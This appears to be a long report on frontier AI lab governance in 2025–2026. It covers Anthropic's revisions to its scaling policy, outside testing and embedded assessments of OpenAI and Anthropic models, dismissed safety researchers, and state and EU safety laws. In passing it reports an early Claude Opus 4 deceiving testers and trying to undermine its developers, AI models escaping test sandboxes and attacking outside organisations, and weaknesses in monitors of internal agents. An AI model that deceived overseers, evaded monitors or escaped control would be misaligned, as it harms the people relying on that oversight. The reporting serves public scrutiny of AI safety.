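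This was the closest a rule came to forcing Anthropic to hold back. The executives were applying a commitment they had made before they knew which model it would affect, and the company had worked out the safeguards months earlier. OpenAI, by contrast, had to devise a standard for Astra after building it. Anthropic changed the launch as a result, but there is no public sign that this delayed the company much. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had separately advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because of its deceptive behaviour.

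If the ASL-3 safeguards had not been ready, the policy would have let Anthropic reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" by other means in the meantime. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, the company also narrowed the security standard by changing a footnote. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders from the threats the standard covered. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so ASL-3 security no longer had to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

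Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may also have been realistic, since it is extremely hard to protect a system from the experts who run it. But the company was about to apply the standard for the first time, and making it easier to meet at that point looks like changing the rule to suit the model.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

When Anthropic introduced the RSP in 2023, it said the system of safety levels implicitly required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The commitment became harder to apply as the models improved. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

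On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Similar doubt had been enough to trigger ASL-3 for Opus 4, but this time the company judged the model to be below the threshold. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

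Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended to the entire industry, and that the company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In place of the commitment, Anthropic promised to publish roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and risk reports that quantify the danger from all the models it has deployed. Anthropic (2026) said it aimed to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

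Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. This argument has some merit, because a pause at Anthropic would not keep dangerous models off the market if OpenAI or a Chinese company released similar ones a few months later.

Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the commitment to pause. Such a promise is only worth having if it holds when rivals are close behind, since that is when a company loses most by stopping. The new risk reports do not replace that promise. Outsiders can read and criticise them, but nobody has to hold back a model because of what they contain.

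Mowshowitz objects more broadly to the strategy behind the policy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei thinks Anthropic can push its rivals to raise their standards by developing leading models responsibly. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by racing to build more powerful AI, Anthropic also leads others to race. He did not think its safety practices were good enough to make up for that, and called even the "top" of this race "woefully inadequate".

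In 2023 Anthropic said that its board had to approve any change to the RSP after consulting the trust, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. If that procedure still applied in 2026, the board and the trust both had a chance to object to version 3.0. The board must have approved it, but the company's published change log does not include the trustees' advice, so it is unclear whether they supported the rewrite, asked for changes or objected unsuccessfully.

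In April Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even if the RSP did not require one. It said this had already been true under version 3.0. But every company has that freedom, and it gives an employee who wants a pause no requirement to cite.

### The restriction on Mythos

That same month, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had access to anything similar.

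The RSP does not seem to have required this decision. Anthropic's log of changes describes thresholds for weapons and AI research but, unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, none for hacking. Anthropic's executives evidently concluded that a model could be too dangerous for general release without crossing any threshold in their policy.

Someone had to measure what Mythos could do, so safety staff and testers must have supplied much of the evidence, and in that sense they probably advised on the decision. No public account describes a recommendation from the trust or a vote by the board.

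In 2024, Anthropic's plans already included vetting customers, and the company still does so. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, describes two forms of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic can therefore restrict dangerous abilities and still sell the model, so it loses less revenue than it would by blocking the release entirely.

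A voluntary restriction is also easy to lift. Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to everyone a month later without breaking any published threshold. A government can also make the decision for the company. In June 2026, an export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

### The announcement of 30 November

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. On 30 November he published a sequel that included several decisions about Anthropic itself.

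Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

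Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) until its filters against misuse improve, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This pause is separate from the training delay, although some headlines conflated the two. Models already released stayed on sale, including Fable 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier.

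As a third measure, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, which ends in January, because the first group is to stay in its new work indefinitely.

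In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote "we recently decided" and did not name a committee. He calls the measures voluntary and says that Anthropic hopes to formalise them over time, so they did not come from an existing rule. The trustees may have heard about the plan in one of their briefings, and Kaplan may have pressed for it, but the public evidence suggests that executives made the decision and safety staff will carry it out.

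Anthropic was also under outside pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against the use of AI to build more capable AI, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. Amodei's waiting period directly addresses the protesters' complaint. The critics may not have caused the announcement, since he had called for a slower pace before the protest, but they gave him another reason to act on that call.

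The decision did not immediately hurt Anthropic with investors. The company had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption, which had spread over the weekend, may have contributed to the rise. Still, the case is a counterexample for executives who expect the market to punish any delay.

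### How much time the delay buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how long the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the length of the delay.

The loss is so large because Anthropic is delaying one stage of work, not stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and some of those improvements will presumably make the January training run better than a November one would have been. Lifland thought the forecast was probably a slight underestimate.

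Lifland rated the 14-day wait more highly. He estimated that if Anthropic applied it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That estimate also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's. The paper attributes the limited effect of a wait to researchers continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

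These forecasts concern technology that does not exist yet, and Lifland calls similar estimates in the same post highly uncertain. They also measure only part of Anthropic's aim. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive just two days later. The estimates are stronger evidence against the idea that such delays alone give society time to prepare.

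Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may fairly describe the commercial cost, but it is harder to verify that Anthropic gave up the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent December refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. An outsider would need to see the original training schedule to check.

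### A rule the company can rewrite

By May 2026 the RSP had gone through eight versions in less than three years.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; more flexible rules |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
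| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Commitment to pause dropped; safety roadmaps and risk reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust gains a role in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

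Some of these revisions made the policy stricter, and a policy on a new technology has to change as people learn more. Anthropic publishes each version, usually with the changes marked. In October 2024 it also disclosed that it had broken its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, which could have made its models look less capable than they were. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal.

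Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. The company's reason was sensible, since rushed testers may miss what a model can do. But missing the three-month deadline did not show that it was too short.

Clarifying a threshold's wording can change which models meet it. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to AI that doubles the rate of progress, and readers could not tell whether this meant overall progress in AI capabilities or only researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is probably harder to reach because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for scarce computing power. The company said the change did not significantly affect the substance of the policy, but a borderline model that would previously have been above the threshold might now fall below it.

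The RSP therefore works best against the ordinary temptation to skip a precaution when a launch is close. Executives must either comply or change a public document, and employees, journalists and the trust can see any change. The policy is much less effective if the leadership decides, after deliberation, that a commitment has become too burdensome. The board is the main check on such a decision, and it evidently allowed the commitment to pause to be dropped.

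Anthropic could commit itself more firmly to its policy and still be able to revise it. It could require a few months' notice before any loosening takes effect, or judge each model by the version in force when its training began. Under either rule, the change of 14 May 2025 would have applied only to models after Opus 4. Anthropic could also give the trust a vote on revisions. Trustees are too far from the evidence to judge every launch, but they have time to study a revision, and they own no shares that would lose value if they rejected it.

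Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Lifland expects many problems with this but supports it because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. The proposal closely resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February. Anthropic could readopt that commitment at any time, but its position is that such a limit should bind its competitors too.

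## Outside testers and their access to unreleased models

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outsiders test some of their models before release, but neither has publicly given a tester a veto over a launch.

Three outside organizations often test AI models before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI agents could act dangerously on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government.

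### What testers usually receive

Outsiders have mostly tested models through an API, which lets them send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The company gives them access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given testers of o3 both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. It named METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes among the organisations it worked with.

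Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished model, and testing the final checkpoint leaves little time before the launch. OpenAI's staff faced the same drawbacks with GPT-4o.

For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. This is much more access than customers get. Testers can use the railfree version to see what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards, and they may find plans in the raw reasoning that don't appear in the final answer.

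METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication. METR had accepted the same condition in November 2025 for its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A legal check for trade secrets is easy to justify, but approval by the communications team is harder to defend because that team's job includes protecting the company's image. METR disclosed the condition at the top of both reports, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

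Access through an API also limits what a tester can establish. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models, partly because it believed OpenAI had not changed the architecture or training in ways that mattered for risk, which a tester cannot confirm just by sending requests to the model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late to address the risks of internal use. Much of the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders don't see.

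Some findings arrive only after launch. The UK institute reported on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations 25 days after OpenAI released the model. That was too late to affect the launch, though the report could still inform customers and influence later models.

### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

The clearest public case of a tester advising against a release comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Before the launch in May 2025, Anthropic asked Apollo to test an early version of the model. Apollo found that when deception would help this version achieve a goal, it deceived people more often than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version to customers or inside the company.

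Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It said the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and that further training had largely fixed this before release.

Anthropic therefore did not release the version Apollo had warned about, but it is doubtful how much of the change was due to Apollo. The company's staff knew about the fault and would probably have kept training the model anyway. The system card also describes no plan to launch the early version, so the advice may not have delayed a release. Apollo most likely confirmed a problem that Anthropic already meant to fix and made it harder to dismiss.

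The early timing helped, because if Apollo had reached the same conclusion about the final version two days before the launch, Anthropic would have had to choose between its launch date and the advice. But testing early also meant that Anthropic had no formal assessment from Apollo of the version it released, and it relied on its own tests to conclude that the model was much less deceptive. A company could give the tester the final version and wait for a second assessment, though its launch date would then depend partly on the tester's schedule.

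Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the embarrassing advice, which it could presumably have left out. Other testers may have given similar advice that developers did not publish.

### Working inside the company

Testers have begun working at the companies' offices, where they can examine safeguards as well as models. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents.

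That exercise contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside the participating companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the report to cover companies rather than single models, and to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. A report like this isn't tied to a particular launch, but it can find a weakness that affects every model a company builds.

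The second embedded assessment followed the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They could not send requests to the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

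METR published its API tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, less than a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Those tests could hardly have revealed that OpenAI's sandboxes had weaknesses or that some monitors were off. This is good evidence for embedded assessments, provided the testers have access to the right systems.

In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for the evaluators' work, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

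### The dismissal of three researchers

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had worked on alignment tests and had also taken part in the investigation.

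OpenAI said its own investigation had confirmed that three safety researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

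On 9 October, after the researchers published a letter about their dismissals, OpenAI said they had violated "clear policies". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers deny acting outside their mandates. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies. Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

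Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

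Wang, by contrast, had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. According to the letter, IT failed to do so, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox alongside her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also deny leaking information for a news story about less monitorable models. They say they had no chance to respond to a rumour about a shared board-level memo because OpenAI never raised the rumour with them.

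Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can share information in good faith and still break a rule. The main disagreement about Korbak and Balesni is whether the rules were clear at the time. Neither OpenAI's statements nor the letter quotes the rules or the messages, so outsiders have little basis for deciding. Wang's case depends on what happened with the email account, so even a clear policy on outside contact would not settle it.

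### The letter to OpenAI's safety bodies

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They count the council among the bodies that "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", but do not say who sits on it or whether it has any power over releases. Its name suggests it only gives advice.

They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise on embedded assessments and not use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR. They also asked it to avoid technical changes that would make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Finally, they urged it to reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

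The last request matters most for testing. Suppose a tester finds a gap in a monitoring log and asks an engineer who knows that a colleague switched the monitor off to speed up an experiment. If the rules clearly allow her to answer, the tester learns this in a minute and can check whether it happened elsewhere. If she thinks she could lose her job for answering, she will refer the question to a manager or the legal department. The tester may get a vague reply a week later, or give up and report that the logs were incomplete.

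Korbak et al. worry that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Uncertainty about the limits would have been enough to cause this fear, whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals.

OpenAI also has legitimate reasons to control these conversations. Disclosing an unfixed security flaw can help attackers, and details of training methods are valuable to competitors. METR and Apollo have worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a tester could carelessly reveal one company's secrets to the other. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work on site may come across sensitive information, and suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out of the building.

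These precautions protect secrets without leaving employees to guess what they may share. A company could also list the topics employees may discuss with a tester and name someone to quickly answer questions about other topics.

### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, so its partnership with METR continued. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gives the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

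| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
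| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a protocol for these assessments that covers scope, a secure on-site environment, oversight and disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, and publication.

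The scope of the assessments could affect a launch, because some assessors will examine models before release. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies, and may find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Transluce could influence several launches if it shows that a test OpenAI relies on doesn't work. But OpenAI has the final say on access. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

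On-site access affects launches less directly, by letting assessors see sensitive evidence and follow up on surprising results. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff have six weeks there, starting in early December. OpenAI provides their devices and workspace.

This is still less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz was glad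 that OpenAI had started voluntarily with credible partners, but thought it had fallen short of Altman's commitment.

Transluce can influence a launch most directly through the arrangements for oversight and disputes. It takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC, and can go directly to the SSC if that fails. The SSC will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Because the SSC can halt a release, a serious warning could reach people with the power to act on it without first going through the executives who want to launch. But Transluce does not say in its announcement that the SSC must respond.

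Conversations with employees could also reveal a problem in time to fix it, though the rules mainly restrict what the public learns. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but it also lets the company keep an employee's accurate account out of a report.

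OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak freely to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything substantial. NPR reports that assessors can ask to speak to more people. These rules are clearer than the ones Korbak described, but an employee who wants to report a problem privately may find them no less intimidating. Von Arx thought only two of the four organisations could talk to employees at all.

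Conflict-of-interest rules affect how much anyone should trust the findings, but are unlikely to change a launch by themselves. They include cooling-off periods, which generally restrict where people can work after an assignment. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs and facilities, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is more questionable. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, which may still make OpenAI's models safer.

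Publishing outside testers' reports mostly informs the public. OpenAI can see Transluce's report before publication and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has similar terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Both testers are allowed to explain how redactions affected their conclusions, so readers can at least know when something important is missing.

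However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI uses internally. If it finds a serious fault in an unreleased model, it can warn the company and the SSC but not the public. OpenAI also gets time to fix problems before publication, which protects users from attackers who might exploit those problems. But a product could launch before anyone outside reads the warning. OpenAI released one Astra model in September and another in November, so a four-month assessment could easily still be running when a model launches.

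Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose that each company name a senior employee who must review the findings, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Testers would still have no veto, but executives would find it harder to launch a model without answering the testers' concerns.

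## Laws that hold companies to their own safety reviews

Outside testers and employees can warn a company about a model, but until recently, whether the company had to respond depended almost entirely on its own policies. Several laws now make parts of those policies legally binding. None of these laws lets a safety body veto a release, although OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware let its board committee halt one.

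A law can require a company to review a product, to act on the result, or to tell the truth about what it did. A company that thoroughly reviews its model, finds it dangerous, launches it anyway and publicly admits all this would violate only a duty to act on the result.

| Law | Duty to review | Duty to act on the result | Duty to tell the truth | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
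| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that covers review before release | Comply with the framework | No materially false statements about severe risks or compliance | State attorney general; $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, described "in detail" | Comply with the framework | Much the same as in California | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
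| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models and assess their risks | Reduce the risks | No misleading answers to official requests | European Commission; 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Order against Facebook | Review the privacy risks of every new or changed product | Maintain safeguards against the risks found | Regular certification by the chief executive | Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department; civil penalties, with personal liability for false certification |

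### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and internal governance. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

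In effect, the company must have some kind of review, but it can choose who conducts it and whether an executive can overrule the reviewers. If its framework forbids a release until a committee approves, the company breaks the law by launching without approval. But if the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, that executive can reject the committee's advice and still comply.

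The duty to tell the truth is less flexible. By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It doesn't have to publish a reviewer's objection, but it would take a legal risk by writing that the review had raised no concerns. The law excuses false statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

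SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The law would therefore not have helped the council that opposed erotic chat at OpenAI, or the Meta staff who wanted to keep cosmetic surgery filters off Instagram.

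Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is also narrow. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, had done so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk by doing so.

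Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier draft also required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether companies followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require these audits, so the attorney general will depend heavily on what companies publish and what their employees report.

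### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its thresholds for revenue and computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

New York's law requires frameworks to describe safety practices "in detail," which should make it harder for companies to satisfy the law with a vague document. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules.

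The Act also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and people the state can contact, though the office can ask for more information. At present, a company could meet this requirement for a model that its own reviewers considered unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

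An earlier, much stricter version would have required companies to publish their safety plans before releasing models, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Both state laws could also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered measures, which could include lawsuits, against state AI laws he considered "onerous and excessive". SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

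### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act relies less on a company's own promises. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company could therefore break the law while fully following its own safety policy, if that policy was weak.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks to be within that level. This comes close to requiring companies to act on their reviews, although each company sets the criteria and makes the judgement itself. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the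 code, while Meta refused.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales and restrict a model's sale in Europe. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

Europe's first major case may concern two incidents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and in a similar episode in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as an investigation.

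By 6 December the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

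The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents, which happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption may be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released that model when it disclosed the attack.

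If the lawyers are right, a company could ignore its reviewers' warnings about an internal test without breaking European law. California law explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, though the public can't see these summaries.

There is less to report from the two states because New York's law is not yet in force and California will not publish its first official summaries of incidents and employee reports before 2027.

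### Protection for employees who report dangers

SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework, so these employees are protected when they report that executives skipped a required review. They can also report a danger that the framework permits, if they have reasonable cause to believe it is severe enough.

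SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protection late in the process, which leaves a significant gap at companies that hire outside experts as red teamers.

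SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include journalists or independent testers, so the law would not clearly have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR. Korbak says OpenAI gave those conversations as the reason for dismissing him. An employee in his position would be safer taking a serious concern to the attorney general than discussing it with the organisation investigating the problem.

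An employee who sues must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask the court for a temporary remedy while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

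Large developers must also give employees an anonymous reporting channel. They must tell an employee who files a report each month what they have done about it, and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report. This could help directors, such as those on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, learn about problems that managers have not mentioned. But a model can launch and attract millions of users between two quarterly reports.

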